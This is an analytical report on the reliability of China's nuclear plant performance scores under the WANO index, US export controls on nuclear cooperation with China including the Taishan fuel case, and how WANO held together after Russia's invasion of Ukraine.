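
The scores that Chinese companies advertise nearly always come from the WANO index, not from a peer review. According to CNNC, WANO uses 14 individual indicators and one composite index. The seventh report gives all 14 for every reactor. They measure:

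- how much electricity the reactor was able to produce, and how much it lost to unplanned problems, forced shutdowns and faults in the grid (four indicators);
- how often it shut down unexpectedly, counting automatic shutdowns alone and then all of them (two);
- how often three safety systems were unavailable, namely emergency water injection, backup feedwater and emergency power (three);
- leaking fuel, water chemistry and workers' total radiation dose (three);
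- accidents among the plant's own staff and among contractors (two).

A sudden reactor shutdown is called a scram. Comparing plants by the plain number of scrams would be unfair, because a reactor that spent half the year under repair had less time to have one. WANO therefore adjusts for the hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that its chain reaction was running:

scram rate = number of scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours critical

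Seven thousand hours is about 80 percent of a year. The Ningde reactor that the sea cucumbers shut down in August 2015 had entered commercial operation only that June, and its scram rate for the year was 1.59. That fits a single scram in about 4,400 hours (1 × 7,000 ÷ 4,400 = 1.59). If the reactor had run for 8,000 hours with one scram, its rate would have been 0.875. A single scram therefore raises the rate more for a reactor that has only just started, which is a good reason to average several years or many reactors.

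The separate counts of automatic and total scrams also matter. Ningde's first reactor had no automatic scrams in 2014 but a total rate of 1.26, so operators must have shut it down by hand. No formula removes every bad incentive. If WANO counted only automatic scrams, a crew could protect its score by shutting the reactor down by hand just before the automatic system acted, but counting every scram might make a crew hesitate to shut it down when it should.

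Other indicators barely distinguish one reactor from another. In 2013, 14 of the 17 reactors listed reported the same value for fuel leaks, 0.037, which looks like the lowest value anyone reports. Every plant reported zero accidents among staff and contractors, which could reflect an excellent year or poor record-keeping. The plants reported a few accidents the following year, so at least some of them were recording accidents.

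### Nearly everyone gets full marks

The index has become much less informative as more reactors reach 100. CNNC's *Nuclear power* (2019) reported full marks for nine of the company's 22 operating reactors. CNNC (2020) announced full marks for 15 the next year. In December 2021 the company expected full marks for 19 of the 22 reactors that qualified for a score, and a record average of 99.51.

The scores can differ very little, because an average of 99.51 means the 22 reactors together fell only about 10.8 points (22 × 0.49) short of the maximum 2,200. The other three reactors account for all of that shortfall, so they averaged about 96.4.

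The 19 reactors with full marks almost certainly did not perform identically. They had different fuel, repairs and shutdowns, so the formula must cap the points for each indicator at some target level. A cap is reasonable if the aim is to bring weak plants up to a standard, and it gives a reactor that already meets the target no reason to take risks for a slightly better figure. But it also makes the index almost useless for ranking good plants, and a reactor's performance can get a little worse for some time before its score drops.

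The rest of China's fleet shows the same trend. According to the Chinese government's 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, 12 reactors had full marks in 2018. By 2023, 33 out of 54 did, according to WNTI.

### Has China ranked first for ten years?

Yan (2026) claims that Chinese reactors have ranked first in the world on WANO's indicators for ten consecutive years, but gives no source or method for this. The claim appears in *China's nuclear sector moves from catching up to global leadership*, an article on the state news site China.org.cn about an event that CNNP hosted in November 2026.

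The claim could mean that China has the highest average score, the most reactors with full marks, or the largest share of reactors with full marks. A country that keeps adding reactors can rise on the second measure even if none of its reactors improve. To check the first or third, an outsider would need ten years of scores for all the other large fleets, calculated in the same way.

WANO designed the index, but the plants supply the data behind every score. Companies can also calculate their own scores. CNNC announced its expected 2021 results before the year ended, citing the latest calculation rules. A company's announcement may be accurate, but it is different from a ranking published by WANO.

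Other sources make more modest claims. WNTI's slides from June 2025 describe China's average as "one of the leading", which would be odd if China had come first for nearly a decade. The government's white paper called the number of perfect scores in 2018 world-leading, but described the reactors' overall performance only as good. More than 80 percent of the indicators were better than the world median, so almost 20 percent may not have been.

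Even if China did come first, the gap between first and second could be tiny. In a fleet of 22 reactors, one reactor that loses 11 points after a long breakdown lowers the average by half a point. When most scores are 100, a breakdown like that could decide which of two countries ranks higher.

China's reactors are also young. About half of those running in April 2026 had started up since the beginning of 2016. Once a new reactor has got through its early faults, it probably needs fewer repairs than one built in the 1970s. The early faults may not count, because a reactor has to meet certain conditions before it gets an index score. CNNC mentioned these conditions without explaining them, but they probably exclude reactors without enough operating history. A fleet of recent reactors may therefore be scored only on the easier years after its early faults have been fixed.

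Pressure to reach 100 can also distort the score. CNNC publicises the number of perfect scores, so plant managers must know that head office cares about them. If their pay or promotion depends on the score, they have a reason to put off a repair that would mean an extra shutdown, or to argue that an injury doesn't meet the definition of an accident. This is a general problem with targets, and there is no public evidence that Chinese plants have manipulated their figures. The risk of distortion is still one more reason to have outsiders visit a plant with a perfect score.

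Chinese reactors appear to perform very well on WANO's measures, probably among the best in the world. A state outlet's claim of ten years in first place remains unverified.

### Events and IAEA findings

Reported events give a less favorable picture of the years when China was starting many reactors. According to the seventh report, there were 113 events from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 62 happened before the reactor had entered commercial operation, and 29 involved reactors that had entered commercial operation since the start of 2013. The 15 older reactors had only 22 events, or about one each every two years.

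The older plants were running steadily while the new ones had a lot of trouble. In 2014 the first reactor at Ningde was able to produce only 57 percent of its possible output, and unplanned problems accounted for about 20 percentage points of the loss. Some trouble is normal when a plant is new, and none of the 113 events can have been very serious. According to the 2019 white paper, no Chinese power reactor had had an event at INES level 2 or above in more than 300 reactor-years, and the rate of minor events was falling.

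A reactor with few or no events can still have an unusual result on another indicator. The first reactor at Ling Ao had no events in the three years, but its figure for fuel leaks in 2015 was 1,661.6, while most reactors reported 0.037. Small leaks from fuel rods happen at plants everywhere, and the operator may have stayed within its limits throughout. CGN's Taishan plant had damaged fuel in 2021, which drew far more attention. In both cases an outsider learns more from the individual indicator than from a count of events or a composite score.

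The IAEA's missions cover matters the index does not measure. In June 2025 an international team spent 17 days at San'ao, a CGN plant on China's east coast that was preparing to start its first reactor. IAEA (2025) reported that the team saw a strong commitment to safety from the managers. The team also praised the plant's digital quality control and its use of AI to help commission the plant and inspect X-ray images.

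It also made three recommendations. Staff needed better training in techniques for preventing mistakes, such as checking a step before carrying it out. The plant had to complete its instructions, equipment procedures and training for a severe accident. The third recommendation concerned people working near live electrical equipment, who did not always follow the safety rules.

In its 2016 report, China had told other governments that all its plants built error-prevention techniques into daily work. San'ao is a new plant with new staff, so the finding means that the industry has to teach these habits again at each new site, not that older plants had failed to adopt them. China is opening new sites faster than any other country. About two weeks later, the IAEA team reviewing China's regulator encouraged it to improve its rules and guidance on nuclear safety inspections.

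Academic researchers outside the industry have also reached a mixed verdict. For *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, Lam, Cheung and colleagues analysed 234 articles from three state-run English-language newspapers and reviewed public documents on Chinese plants. They considered reactor design and safe operation to be strengths, and the weaknesses to be too little transparency, too few safety specialists, a safety culture that was not strong enough, and responsibilities split among too many institutions.

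Their newspaper analysis also suggests that official attention to safety fades. Relative to the length of the articles, the word "safety" appeared about four times as often in the three years after Fukushima as before. In the next three years, its frequency fell by more than half. Newspapers are a crude measure of what officials care about, and the researchers also relied heavily on official documents to judge the plants. But Lam and colleagues were not promoting a plant of their own, and a plant could score 100 on the WANO index and still have the weaknesses they identified.

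### Did WANO's reviews cause the record?

No public evidence shows that WANO's reviews caused China's good record. Most of the country's reactors are modern, the regulator licenses them in stages, domestic reviews are frequent, and crews have gained experience with each new unit of the same design. Any of these could explain high scores. As with INPO in the United States, there is no comparable group of plants that went without peer reviews.

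The events of 2013 to 2015 do not prove that the reviews failed, either. WANO reviewed the first reactor at Fuqing in January 2014, and the plant then reported 12 events there over that year and the next. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the review, and a team watching people at work would be unlikely to find problems such as software faults and marine animals.

A stronger test would compare what happened after similar plants received different findings, or check whether the weaknesses WANO identified in one review were gone by the next. WANO could do this with its own reports, which outsiders don't have. Until someone publishes such a test, the best evidence of an effect in China is CNNP's working group. It supports the fairly small claim that WANO's reviews helped persuade a large operator to change how it trains its crews.

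## Did exchange with American operators survive US-China rivalry?

Some exchange with American operators survived. Westinghouse engineers were still working alongside Chinese crews at Sanmen a year after Washington tightened its nuclear export policy in 2018, and that policy favours help with reactor safety. CGN is the big exception, because American officials now refuse any transfer to it by default. Exchange through WANO is the hardest to judge, since neither WANO nor the American operators publish what they share with Chinese plants.

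Experience can pass between the two countries' plants in four ways. WANO circulates event reports and organises reviews. Plants with the same reactor can contact each other directly. The vendor can pass on lessons from one customer to another, and the two regulators can exchange information. American export rules affect each of these differently, so a Westinghouse engineer's presence at a Chinese plant doesn't show that any American utility is talking to it.

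### An American reactor that China ran first

American operators learned about running the AP1000, a US design, from plants in China, whereas the buyer of a foreign reactor usually learns from plants in the vendor's home country. Power Magazine reported that Sanmen's first reactor joined the grid on 30 June 2018 and reached full power on 11 August. Vogtle, Southern Company's plant in Georgia and the only American site with AP1000s, did not have one in commercial service until July 2023, so for about five years nearly all knowledge of how to run an AP1000 came from China.

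By then, Chinese and American engineers had spent years working on the reactor's coolant pumps, which push water through the core. *AP1000 主泵* ("AP1000 main pump"), a Chinese company's account of the project, reports 108 high-level meetings with the American side about the pumps over eight years. A pump fit to install reached Sanmen by ship from Philadelphia on 30 December 2015, after the site's engineers had waited four years. These figures come from the company itself, but it had little reason to invent such a long delay.

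In 2015 the American government told Congress that China might use the same pumps' unusual sealed design in naval reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018). The government saw a military risk in the same details that engineers on both sides needed to discuss to make the reactor work.

Chinese staff were also due to help build Vogtle. *Technical support for US nuclear project* (Wei, 2012) reported a contract between State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation, now part of SPIC, and Shaw Power Group, which was building the plant with Westinghouse. The Chinese company would send people over four years, starting with six planners and electrical engineers who had worked on AP1000s. Shaw's president, Eli Smith, said China had technical experience his company lacked and the US government had approved the arrangement years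 before.

Smith's remark is the clearest public acknowledgement by an American company that it could learn from China about the AP1000. He was talking to a Chinese state newspaper about a contract he had just signed, so he was bound to be polite. The article shows that the exchange was planned, but not how many engineers went or whether they helped.

Westinghouse also kept helping the Chinese plants after they started up. It said its experts worked with Sanmen's staff during the first AP1000 refuelling outage, in December 2019, and gave urgent technical support on critical issues. The Chinese AP1000s' first refuelling outages got shorter each time, from about 47 days for the first to 28 days at Sanmen's second reactor. Westinghouse's account is publicity, but Miao Yamin, who chaired the Sanmen company, confirmed that the two teams had openly exchanged lessons after each outage. Westinghouse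 could apply what it learned in China at Vogtle, where AP1000s were still under construction.

The most recent claim of direct exchange also concerns Vogtle. In November 2026 Yan reported that Han Jie, a chief technician at Sanmen, had gone to Vogtle on a technical support mission and helped solve longstanding equipment problems. According to Yan, the work of Han's team changed the Americans' opinion of Chinese technical ability. Yan doesn't say when the mission took place or what the equipment was. Han probably went after 2023, because he specialises in AP1000s and a new reactor has to run for a while before its problems become longstanding.

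No confirmation from Southern Company, INPO or the NRC has been found, and the article does not credit WANO. "Technical support mission" sounds like WANO's term for sending specialists to a plant, but Southern or Westinghouse could equally have invited Han. The story is plausible because Sanmen's technicians had worked on the same equipment for years longer than Vogtle's. But the same article claimed that China had ranked first on WANO's indicators for ten years, so the story needs confirmation from an American source.

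American companies may soon have more reason to ask for this kind of help. *Six AP1000 reactors eyed for Kentucky nuclear power facility* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reported plans for up to six more AP1000s, and the NRC renewed its certification of the design that same month. NucNet (2026) counted 12 CAP1000s, the Chinese version of the design, under construction. Together with the four original AP1000s, these would give China 16 reactors of this family, compared with two in America today.

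### What Part 810 controls

The US Department of Energy controls exports of nuclear know-how through a regulation called Part 810. Under the department's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), controlled technology includes operating manuals, training and consulting, and "use" of a reactor includes its maintenance and repair. The controls apply to the reactor, the equipment that regulates its power, and anything that normally carries or controls its main cooling water. They don't cover turbines and other equipment that any power station might have, or information that is already public.

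WANO's work is largely advice on operation and maintenance, so some of it can fall under Part 810. An engineer from an American utility who joins a review at Haiyang can criticise the upkeep of the turbine without worrying about this regulation, but if he explains how his own plant repairs a reactor coolant pump, he may be exporting controlled technology. Giving the same explanation to a Chinese visitor in Georgia would also count as an export to China, because the rule depends on the listener's nationality. Many WANO findings, such as that supervisors seldom visit the maintenance crews, probably contain nothing controlled.

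WANO is a British company, but INPO, the American utilities and their staff must obey Part 810 even when they work abroad. An event report from an American plant could contain controlled details. Somebody presumably checks such reports before they go to China, but there is no public description of how.

The energy secretary has approved ordinary transfers in advance for many countries, but not for China. Industry groups asked the Energy Department to reconsider China, Russia and India, but it refused (Federal Register, 2015). An American company therefore normally needs a specific authorisation for China. The department has a laboratory analyse the request, consults other agencies and needs the State Department's agreement. American diplomats also usually have to obtain written assurances from the Chinese government. Since 2016, Congress has required at least 14 days' notice of any such authorisation.

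This would be far too slow in an emergency, so the regulation has quicker routes for safety. The table summarises them from the government's online text of the rule as of June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*). The safeguards in the second row are the IAEA's weapons inspections.

| Activity | Main condition | Department of Energy's role |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or correcting a radiological emergency | A significant danger to people off site, current or imminent, that other means cannot deal with | The work can go ahead if the department does not object within 48 hours |
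| Operational safety help for a reactor abroad | An existing civilian reactor under IAEA safeguards | It must approve in writing within 45 days |
| Operational safety help for a plant in the United States | An existing, planned or new civilian plant | It must approve in writing within 45 days |
| Work by IAEA employees, or work for the IAEA that the US government sponsors or approves | No sensitive technology such as uranium enrichment | It receives a report after the work has started |

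If the department does not reply, the company can go ahead in an emergency, but under the 45-day provisions it must wait for written approval.

### Is WANO's work exempt?

The US Energy Department's Part 810 regulation makes special provision for the IAEA but does not mention WANO. The department's 2016 guidance lists WANO and INPO benchmarking at American plants as "generally authorized", but requires the company to notify the department in advance and get its approval. WANO therefore has a recognised route through the controls that is quicker than a specific authorisation. *Energy Department Revises its Part 810 Guidance on Nuclear Export Controls* (Roma, Stenger and colleagues, 2016) identifies the guidance's reference to WANO as new.

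That example covers visits to plants in the United States. The department reasoned in 2015 that foreign experts who come to help an American plant are not receiving assistance, and that anything they learn there incidentally is not a significant proliferation risk. If Han Jie's hosts at Vogtle showed him controlled technology, they probably used this provision or another authorisation, so the department may have a record of his visit.

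Americans have less freedom to help a Chinese plant. During the same rulemaking, American utilities asked the department to extend the safety provision to new reactors abroad, so that operators' advice could improve a plant while it was still being designed. The department refused because it considered help with design and construction a much higher proliferation risk. It is unclear whether a reactor awaiting its WANO pre-startup review counts as "existing" under the provision.

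At least one American nevertheless took part in such a review in China, at Tianwan's fourth reactor in mid-2018. Applications for nuclear exports to China had been on hold since 2017, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. The reviewer may have had an older authorisation or a quick safety approval, or may have avoided controlled subjects.

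This is the best public evidence that people could still meet through WANO while ordinary nuclear exports were stalled. But it is a single review team from three months before the new policy, so it can't show what happened later. The complaints about export controls in WANO's 2025 guideline suggest that the controls do cause trouble.

### From the 2018 policy to the licence suspensions of 2025

The Trump administration began reviewing nuclear cooperation with China in 2017. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said China had stepped up its efforts to acquire American technology, partly by illicit means, for its armed forces and for commercial advantage. American officials said the technology could be used for submarines and for floating reactors in the South China Sea. When the new policy took effect on 11 October 2018, nearly 30 requests for Part 810 authorisations were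 pending. In the Department of Energy's announcement, Energy Secretary Rick Perry said the United States could not ignore China's attempts to get nuclear technology outside the agreed channels.

Under the Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials start with a presumption in favour of new transfers for operational safety, as long as a technical analysis shows a real safety benefit and they are satisfied with the recipient. They apply the same presumption to components for the AP1000 and CAP1000. They start with a presumption against most other new technology, small and advanced reactors, and equipment for the Hualong One, which competes with American designs.

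So the policy, as written, protected the kind of help that matters most to WANO. Daily Energy Insider reported that the policy appeared to have little effect on transfers already approved for the AP1000s, which is consistent with Westinghouse's work at Sanmen in 2019. Officials can still refuse a request the policy favours if they consider the risk too great, and there is no public count of how many safety requests they have approved.

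CGN got much harsher treatment. In 2016 the US government indicted the company, along with a naturalised American citizen and his firm, for conspiring to help develop and produce nuclear material in China without authorisation. According to the indictment, the aim was to help CGN design and make reactor components faster and more cheaply. The American pleaded guilty in January 2017. Under the 2018 policy, the US government presumptively denies any transfer to CGN until it is satisfied with the company's response to the charges.

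In August 2019 the Commerce Department also put CGN and three affiliates on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. Its stated reason was that they had engaged in or enabled efforts to acquire advanced American nuclear technology and material for military use (Federal Register, 2019). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2018 policy had dealt with specifically nuclear exports, and the listing extended the restrictions to ordinary commercial goods, software and technology. CGN called the impact "controllable" (Zhang, 2019, *US Blacklisting Impact Is 'Controllable,' China General Nuclear Power Says*).

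American policy now treats Chinese plants differently depending on who owns them, even when their reactors are similar. NRC's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* names CGN's Lufeng plant, which has two of the CAP1000s under construction, as a site for which officials presume they will deny export applications. CNNC can expect officials to look more favourably on requests for American parts for the same type of reactor at Sanmen. CGN's new crews at Lufeng will have the same questions as the crews at Sanmen.

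The restrictions widened in 2025. Four people told Reuters that the Commerce Department had suspended licences to sell parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear plants (*US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China*, Oman Observer, 2025). Two of them said the suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Business Recorder's version of the story. The department did not comment on the nuclear suspensions, but on 28 May it had said it was reviewing strategic exports to China and had suspended some licences during the review, StratNews Global reported.

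The suspensions came during a trade war in which China was restricting exports of critical metals. Reuters could not establish whether the nuclear measures were connected to the trade war or how long they would last. The suspensions applied to equipment, so they did not stop WANO reviews, but a plant that cannot get replacement parts has more difficulty fixing maintenance problems that reviewers identify. They also showed that Washington could suddenly interrupt a vendor's support, even for plants that the 2018 policy favoured.

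American nuclear export controls may not affect China much. American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who thinks American curbs have "real teeth" in chipmaking but not in nuclear power, where Chinese suppliers have replaced many imports. A Chinese analyst may have an interest in saying so, but the CAP1000 programme supports the claim. However, as China replaces American suppliers, it loses one of its regular reasons to talk to American engineers.

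The 2018 policy outlasted the dispute. The NRC's page on the policy still listed the same presumptions when the agency last reviewed it in October 2025, and the safety provisions of Part 810 were in force in June 2026. No later change to either is known. It is less clear whether the suppliers got their licences back.

### Damaged fuel at Taishan

The safety provisions came under the most public pressure over Taishan, a CGN plant in which EDF has a 30 percent stake. By 2021 damaged fuel rods in the first reactor were releasing radioactive gases into the cooling water. In early June Framatome, the French vendor, asked the US Department of Energy for permission to use American technical help.

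The problem became public on 14 June, when CNN reported that Framatome had warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and had accused the Chinese regulator of raising the limits for radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown. The wording of the warning resembles the emergency provision of Part 810. CGN was on the Entity List, so an ordinary request had little chance of approval, and the other safety provision could take 45 days. Framatome therefore had a legal reason to describe the problem as an emergency. American officials told CNN that they did not think the plant had reached a crisis.

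The Chinese regulator replied two days later that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and that no radioactivity had leaked into the environment. It denied raising any limit outside the plant and said it had approved a limit on gases in the cooling water.

EDF was more cautious, saying on 22 July that in France it would have shut the reactor down to examine the fuel and stop the damage getting worse, but that the decision belonged to the joint company that runs Taishan. CGN shut the reactor down on 30 July to find the cause and replace the damaged fuel. The reactor returned to the grid in August 2022, more than a year later.

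It is not publicly known whether the US government gave Framatome permission, so we can't conclude from this case that export controls delayed the repair. The case does reveal a weakness in the rules. The 48-hour provision applies only once people outside the plant are in danger, but engineers would like to deal with damaged fuel long before then. A company that wants to help earlier needs written approval, and under the 2018 policy, officials must presume against any transfer to CGN. The company can wait, do without American expertise, or exaggerate the problem.

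WANO is not known to have played any part in the Taishan case. Taishan and EDF both belong to its Paris centre, which could have advised them in confidence. But EDF was a part-owner of the plant and Framatome had supplied the reactor, so Taishan did not need WANO to reach French experts.

### Contact between regulators

Part 810 barely restricts exchange between the two countries' regulators, because it doesn't cover activities that the NRC sponsors. The regulators also had a good reason to talk, since China's had to license the AP1000, an American design that had never run anywhere. The World Nuclear Association describes the two agencies as working closely on it, and says the Chinese side adopted some parallel regulations. The description is undated, and no public account from the NRC confirms that the cooperation was still close in 2026.

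Chinese engineers can also learn from the NRC without official cooperation, because the agency does much of its work in public. In *About TeleConference of NRC on July 30, 2020*, an email released by the NRC, Peng (2020), an engineer at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, thanked the agency for a teleconference on the safety review of changes to Vogtle's licence. She had listened in and wanted to discuss valves that seal off the containment building. Anyone in China can follow the licensing of an American plant this way, whatever the state of relations between the two governments, though Americans cannot follow a Chinese plant nearly as closely.

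### What continued, narrowed and stopped

| Exchange | Position in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WANO reports and reviews | Probably continuing, with limits on what Americans can share | Haiyang and Southern Nuclear both belong to the Atlanta centre. An American helped review Tianwan in 2018. Nobody has published the amount of exchange since. |
| Direct contact between AP1000 plants | Probably continuing | Yan's undated account of a visit to Vogtle, without American confirmation |
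| Vendor support for CNNC and SPIC | Continued after 2018, then narrowed in 2025 | Westinghouse's and its customer's account of Sanmen, and Reuters' unnamed sources on the suspended licences |
| Contact between regulators | Unknown | An undated description by the World Nuclear Association |
| American nuclear exports to CGN | Almost certainly stopped, apart from possible emergency help | The published policy and the Entity List |

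The restrictions are much better documented than the exchange that continued, because governments publish restrictions, while operators have little to gain from telling Congress or Beijing how much they help each other. American companies must notify the Department of Energy before they give safety help or host a WANO benchmarking visit. The department could settle part of the question by publishing a yearly count of the notices involving China, which would show whether the exchange is growing or shrinking without revealing anything about a plant.

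## Did WANO hold together after Russia invaded Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine strained relations between Russia's state operator, Rosenergoatom, and WANO's Ukrainian and Western members. It did not visibly strain exchange between Chinese and Russian operators, so for Chinese operators the war was a test of WANO as a whole.

WANO held together, and no member is known to have left over the war. In May 2026 the heads of Rosenergoatom and INPO still sat on its board with two Chinese executives. WANO managed this by moving the Ukrainians to another regional centre and not saying publicly who was to blame.

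### Tianwan and the Moscow Centre

China's main link with the Moscow Centre is Tianwan, whose first four reactors are Russian VVERs, a type of pressurised-water reactor. Russia and China agreed in 2018 to build two more there. Work on the second, unit 8, started in February 2022, the month of the invasion.

Construction continued through the war. World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026) reported on 1 December that unit 7 had entered commercial operation after a 100-hour run at full power. The unit was loaded with fuel in August and connected to the grid on 8 October. Unit 8 should follow in 2027. Rosatom, Rosenergoatom's parent company, lists in *Russian Atoms Join European Nuclear* two more reactors of the same design that it is helping to build at Xudabao, another Chinese plant.

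The Moscow Centre organised the pre-startup reviews of Tianwan's fourth and sixth units, and WANO's rules required one for unit 7 too. The centre also brings staff together for routine work, such as a three-day meeting in April 2026 at Russia's Novovoronezh plant on keeping repair documents up to date. Participants came from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*.

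Beijing had no objection to any of this. In September 2022 the IAEA's board voted 26 to 2, with only Russia and China against, for a resolution calling on Russia to end its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, as Nuclear News reported in *IAEA demands Russian exit from Zaporizhzhia* (2022). A Chinese engineer who works with Russians is therefore in a much easier position than an American who works with CGN.

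### Ukraine leaves the Moscow Centre

Russian troops captured Chernobyl on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, and Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe, on 4 March. Ukraine's plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre since 1989, so the office responsible for helping them was in the invading country's capital.

On 9 March Chernobyl lost its outside power supply. A store there held more than 20,000 used fuel assemblies and relied on electric pumps for cooling. Petro Kotin, the head of Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, said on television that day that staff at the Moscow Centre should be shouting about what was happening to one of their members, "but we don't hear any voices" (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian nuclear scientists should shout about seizure of Ukrainian NPPs*). Anyone working in Moscow had good reason to be afraid of speaking out, but a support office is not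 much use to a member in an emergency if its staff are too afraid to mention it.

On 31 March WANO's board accepted Energoatom's application to move to the Paris Centre with all its plants. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists Zaporizhzhia among them, so WANO still treated the plant as Energoatom's four weeks into the occupation. Russian forces left Chernobyl the same day, looting it on their way out, according to the Ukrainian parliament's bulletin *Ситуація на атомних об’єктах України станом на 31.03.2022* (2022).

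The board could act this quickly partly because the two centres had already agreed on much of the change. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* (2019) described a memorandum under which the Paris Centre would carry out all of Energoatom's peer reviews from 2022. The Moscow Centre's chairman also signed it. The transfer is therefore weaker evidence of how WANO handles a crisis than it first appears.

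Chornobyl NPP, the state enterprise that runs the Chernobyl site, is a separate member, and it moved from WANO's Moscow Centre to its Paris Centre on 6 July. It said that the invasion had made it impossible to stay, and that the "last argument" was the Moscow Centre's failure to condemn Russia's actions. It also said that it valued WANO and would keep taking part in exchanges of experts.

WANO's regional centres made this compromise possible. The Ukrainians could leave the Moscow centre and stay in WANO, the board did not have to choose between them and Rosenergoatom, and Tianwan's operator did not have to do anything.

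The move put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because all its working reactors are VVERs and Russia has the most experience with them. In 2025 Energoatom and several European operators formed a VVER working group under the Paris Centre, according to Energoatom (2026). The Czech plants also have VVERs and once fell within the Moscow Centre's area, but ČEZ's nuclear chief, Bohdan Zronek, now represents the Paris Centre on WANO's board. It isn't publicly known when or why ČEZ moved, so the war may not have been a factor.

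### What else Ukraine asked for

Kotin asked for more than a transfer. Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism* lists four proposals he put to the heads of the Paris, Atlanta and Tokyo centres in March 2022.

| Kotin's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Let Energoatom work with WANO through Paris or Atlanta | The board moved it to Paris on 31 March. |
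| Create a new centre for VVER operators and consider closing the Moscow Centre | The Moscow Centre is still open. Paris has a VVER working group but there is no new centre. |
| Appeal to the UN, NATO and governments to keep Russian aircraft out of Ukraine's skies and Russian troops 30 km from nuclear sites | WANO asked for no interference with operators and later backed a protection zone at Zaporizhzhia. It is not known to have called for a no-fly zone. |
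| Consider urgent missions to Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia without the Moscow Centre | WANO supported the IAEA's visits. It is not known to have sent its own team to Zaporizhzhia. |

Expelling Rosenergoatom was not on the list, and no public evidence shows that any member formally proposed it, so it would be wrong to say that WANO refused to expel the Russians. Closing the Moscow Centre would have been severe, but Rosenergoatom could in principle have joined another centre. So could Tianwan's operator, which would have lost its centre because of a war it had no part in.

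Outside WANO, Ukraine has asked for Russia's exclusion. In January 2026 it raised the possibility of suspending Russia from the IAEA's board of governors, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026). It also urged governments to limit cooperation with Rosatom "in all possible areas", RBC-Ukraine reported. Taken literally, that would include much of what WANO does with Russian plants.

### What WANO could not do at Zaporizhzhia

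Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in October 2022 that WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review of Zaporizhzhia immediately, but could not until it was sure its people would be safe (World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had visited the plant that September and was negotiating with the Russian and Ukrainian presidents over a protection zone around it. WANO had no comparable access to heads of state, and World Nuclear News reported in 2023 that WANO lacked the IAEA's diplomatic ability to send people to the site.

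In March 2022, WANO opened a crisis information centre to send members confirmed news about the Ukrainian plants, because so much on social media was unverified. It repeatedly supported the IAEA's seven "pillars" of nuclear safety in wartime, which include a secure power supply and staff who can make decisions without undue pressure. It later joined the IAEA in demanding an end to shelling around Zaporizhzhia. By 2023, WANO had carried out a virtual mission to support plant operators in Ukraine, but it has not published which plants took part or what they learned.

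Even if reviewers could have reached Zaporizhzhia safely, they could hardly have done a normal review, because people working under military occupation cannot safely talk about what goes wrong. The biggest problem was the presence of an army, which the plant's managers could not remove.

Even deciding who should receive the report would have been hard. WANO had moved the plant to its Paris centre as part of Energoatom, but in October 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered the plant's transfer to Russian control. Ukraine called the decree void. In December 2025 the plant's Russian management said it had fully adopted Rosenergoatom's standard organisation and that all staff had completed the required certification (TASS's *ZNPP completes transition to Russia nuke plants operator structure*). The Russian regulator has also licensed two of the six reactors, and Rosatom planned to apply for licences for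 the other four by the end of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. Nobody at the plant would have to act on findings sent to Energoatom, but if WANO sent them to the Russian managers, it would seem to accept the seizure.

WANO has been more useful to the plants Ukraine still controls. At the end of 2025, South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi carried out self-assessments using WANO's methods, and Energoatom was to begin WANO's enhanced performance monitoring at three plants in 2026, within the limits of martial law (Energoatom (2026)). The company said the self-assessments had confirmed a high level of operation, though this is its judgement of its own plants. Remote monitoring suits a country under bombardment because it doesn't depend on a visiting team.

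### A resolution that both sides could accept

At WANO's 2022 general meeting in Prague, the board resolved to keep the association united in supporting Zaporizhzhia and to ensure that no member's plant became isolated. The board updated this resolution at the next general meeting, in Abu Dhabi, on 28 September 2024.

In the new text, WANO (2024) called military activity near Zaporizhzhia, Kursk and other nuclear facilities a "persistent and unacceptable risk to nuclear safety". Kursk is a Russian plant, and Ukrainian forces had entered the surrounding region the month before. The board promised to support both plants within WANO's powers and repeated that no member's plant should be cut off from the industry. It also urged all members to review the recommendations in WANO's most important operating experience reports, so that their plants would be ready for armed conflict, severe weather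 or other disruption.

The resolution didn't say who had started the war or who was occupying Zaporizhzhia. By naming Kursk as well, the board could present the danger as one that Russian and Ukrainian operators shared. They did share it, since a damaged reactor at either plant could contaminate people in both countries, but the resolution also grouped Zaporizhzhia, which Russia had seized, with a Russian-owned plant.

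The board passed the resolution on behalf of all members, but no public record shows how individual governors voted. Rosenergoatom's head, Alexander Shutikov, attended the Abu Dhabi meeting, according to TASS. Afterwards, a representative of Zaporizhzhia's Russian operator told TASS that Russia would keep working with the IAEA at the plant. TASS did not make clear whether the representative had been a delegate.

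In May 2026, WANO still listed Shutikov on its board, together with INPO head Robert Willard, Cédric Lewandowski of France's EDF, and the two Chinese governors, Zhang Yi and Zhengyu Zou. None of the eleven regional governors came from Ukraine.

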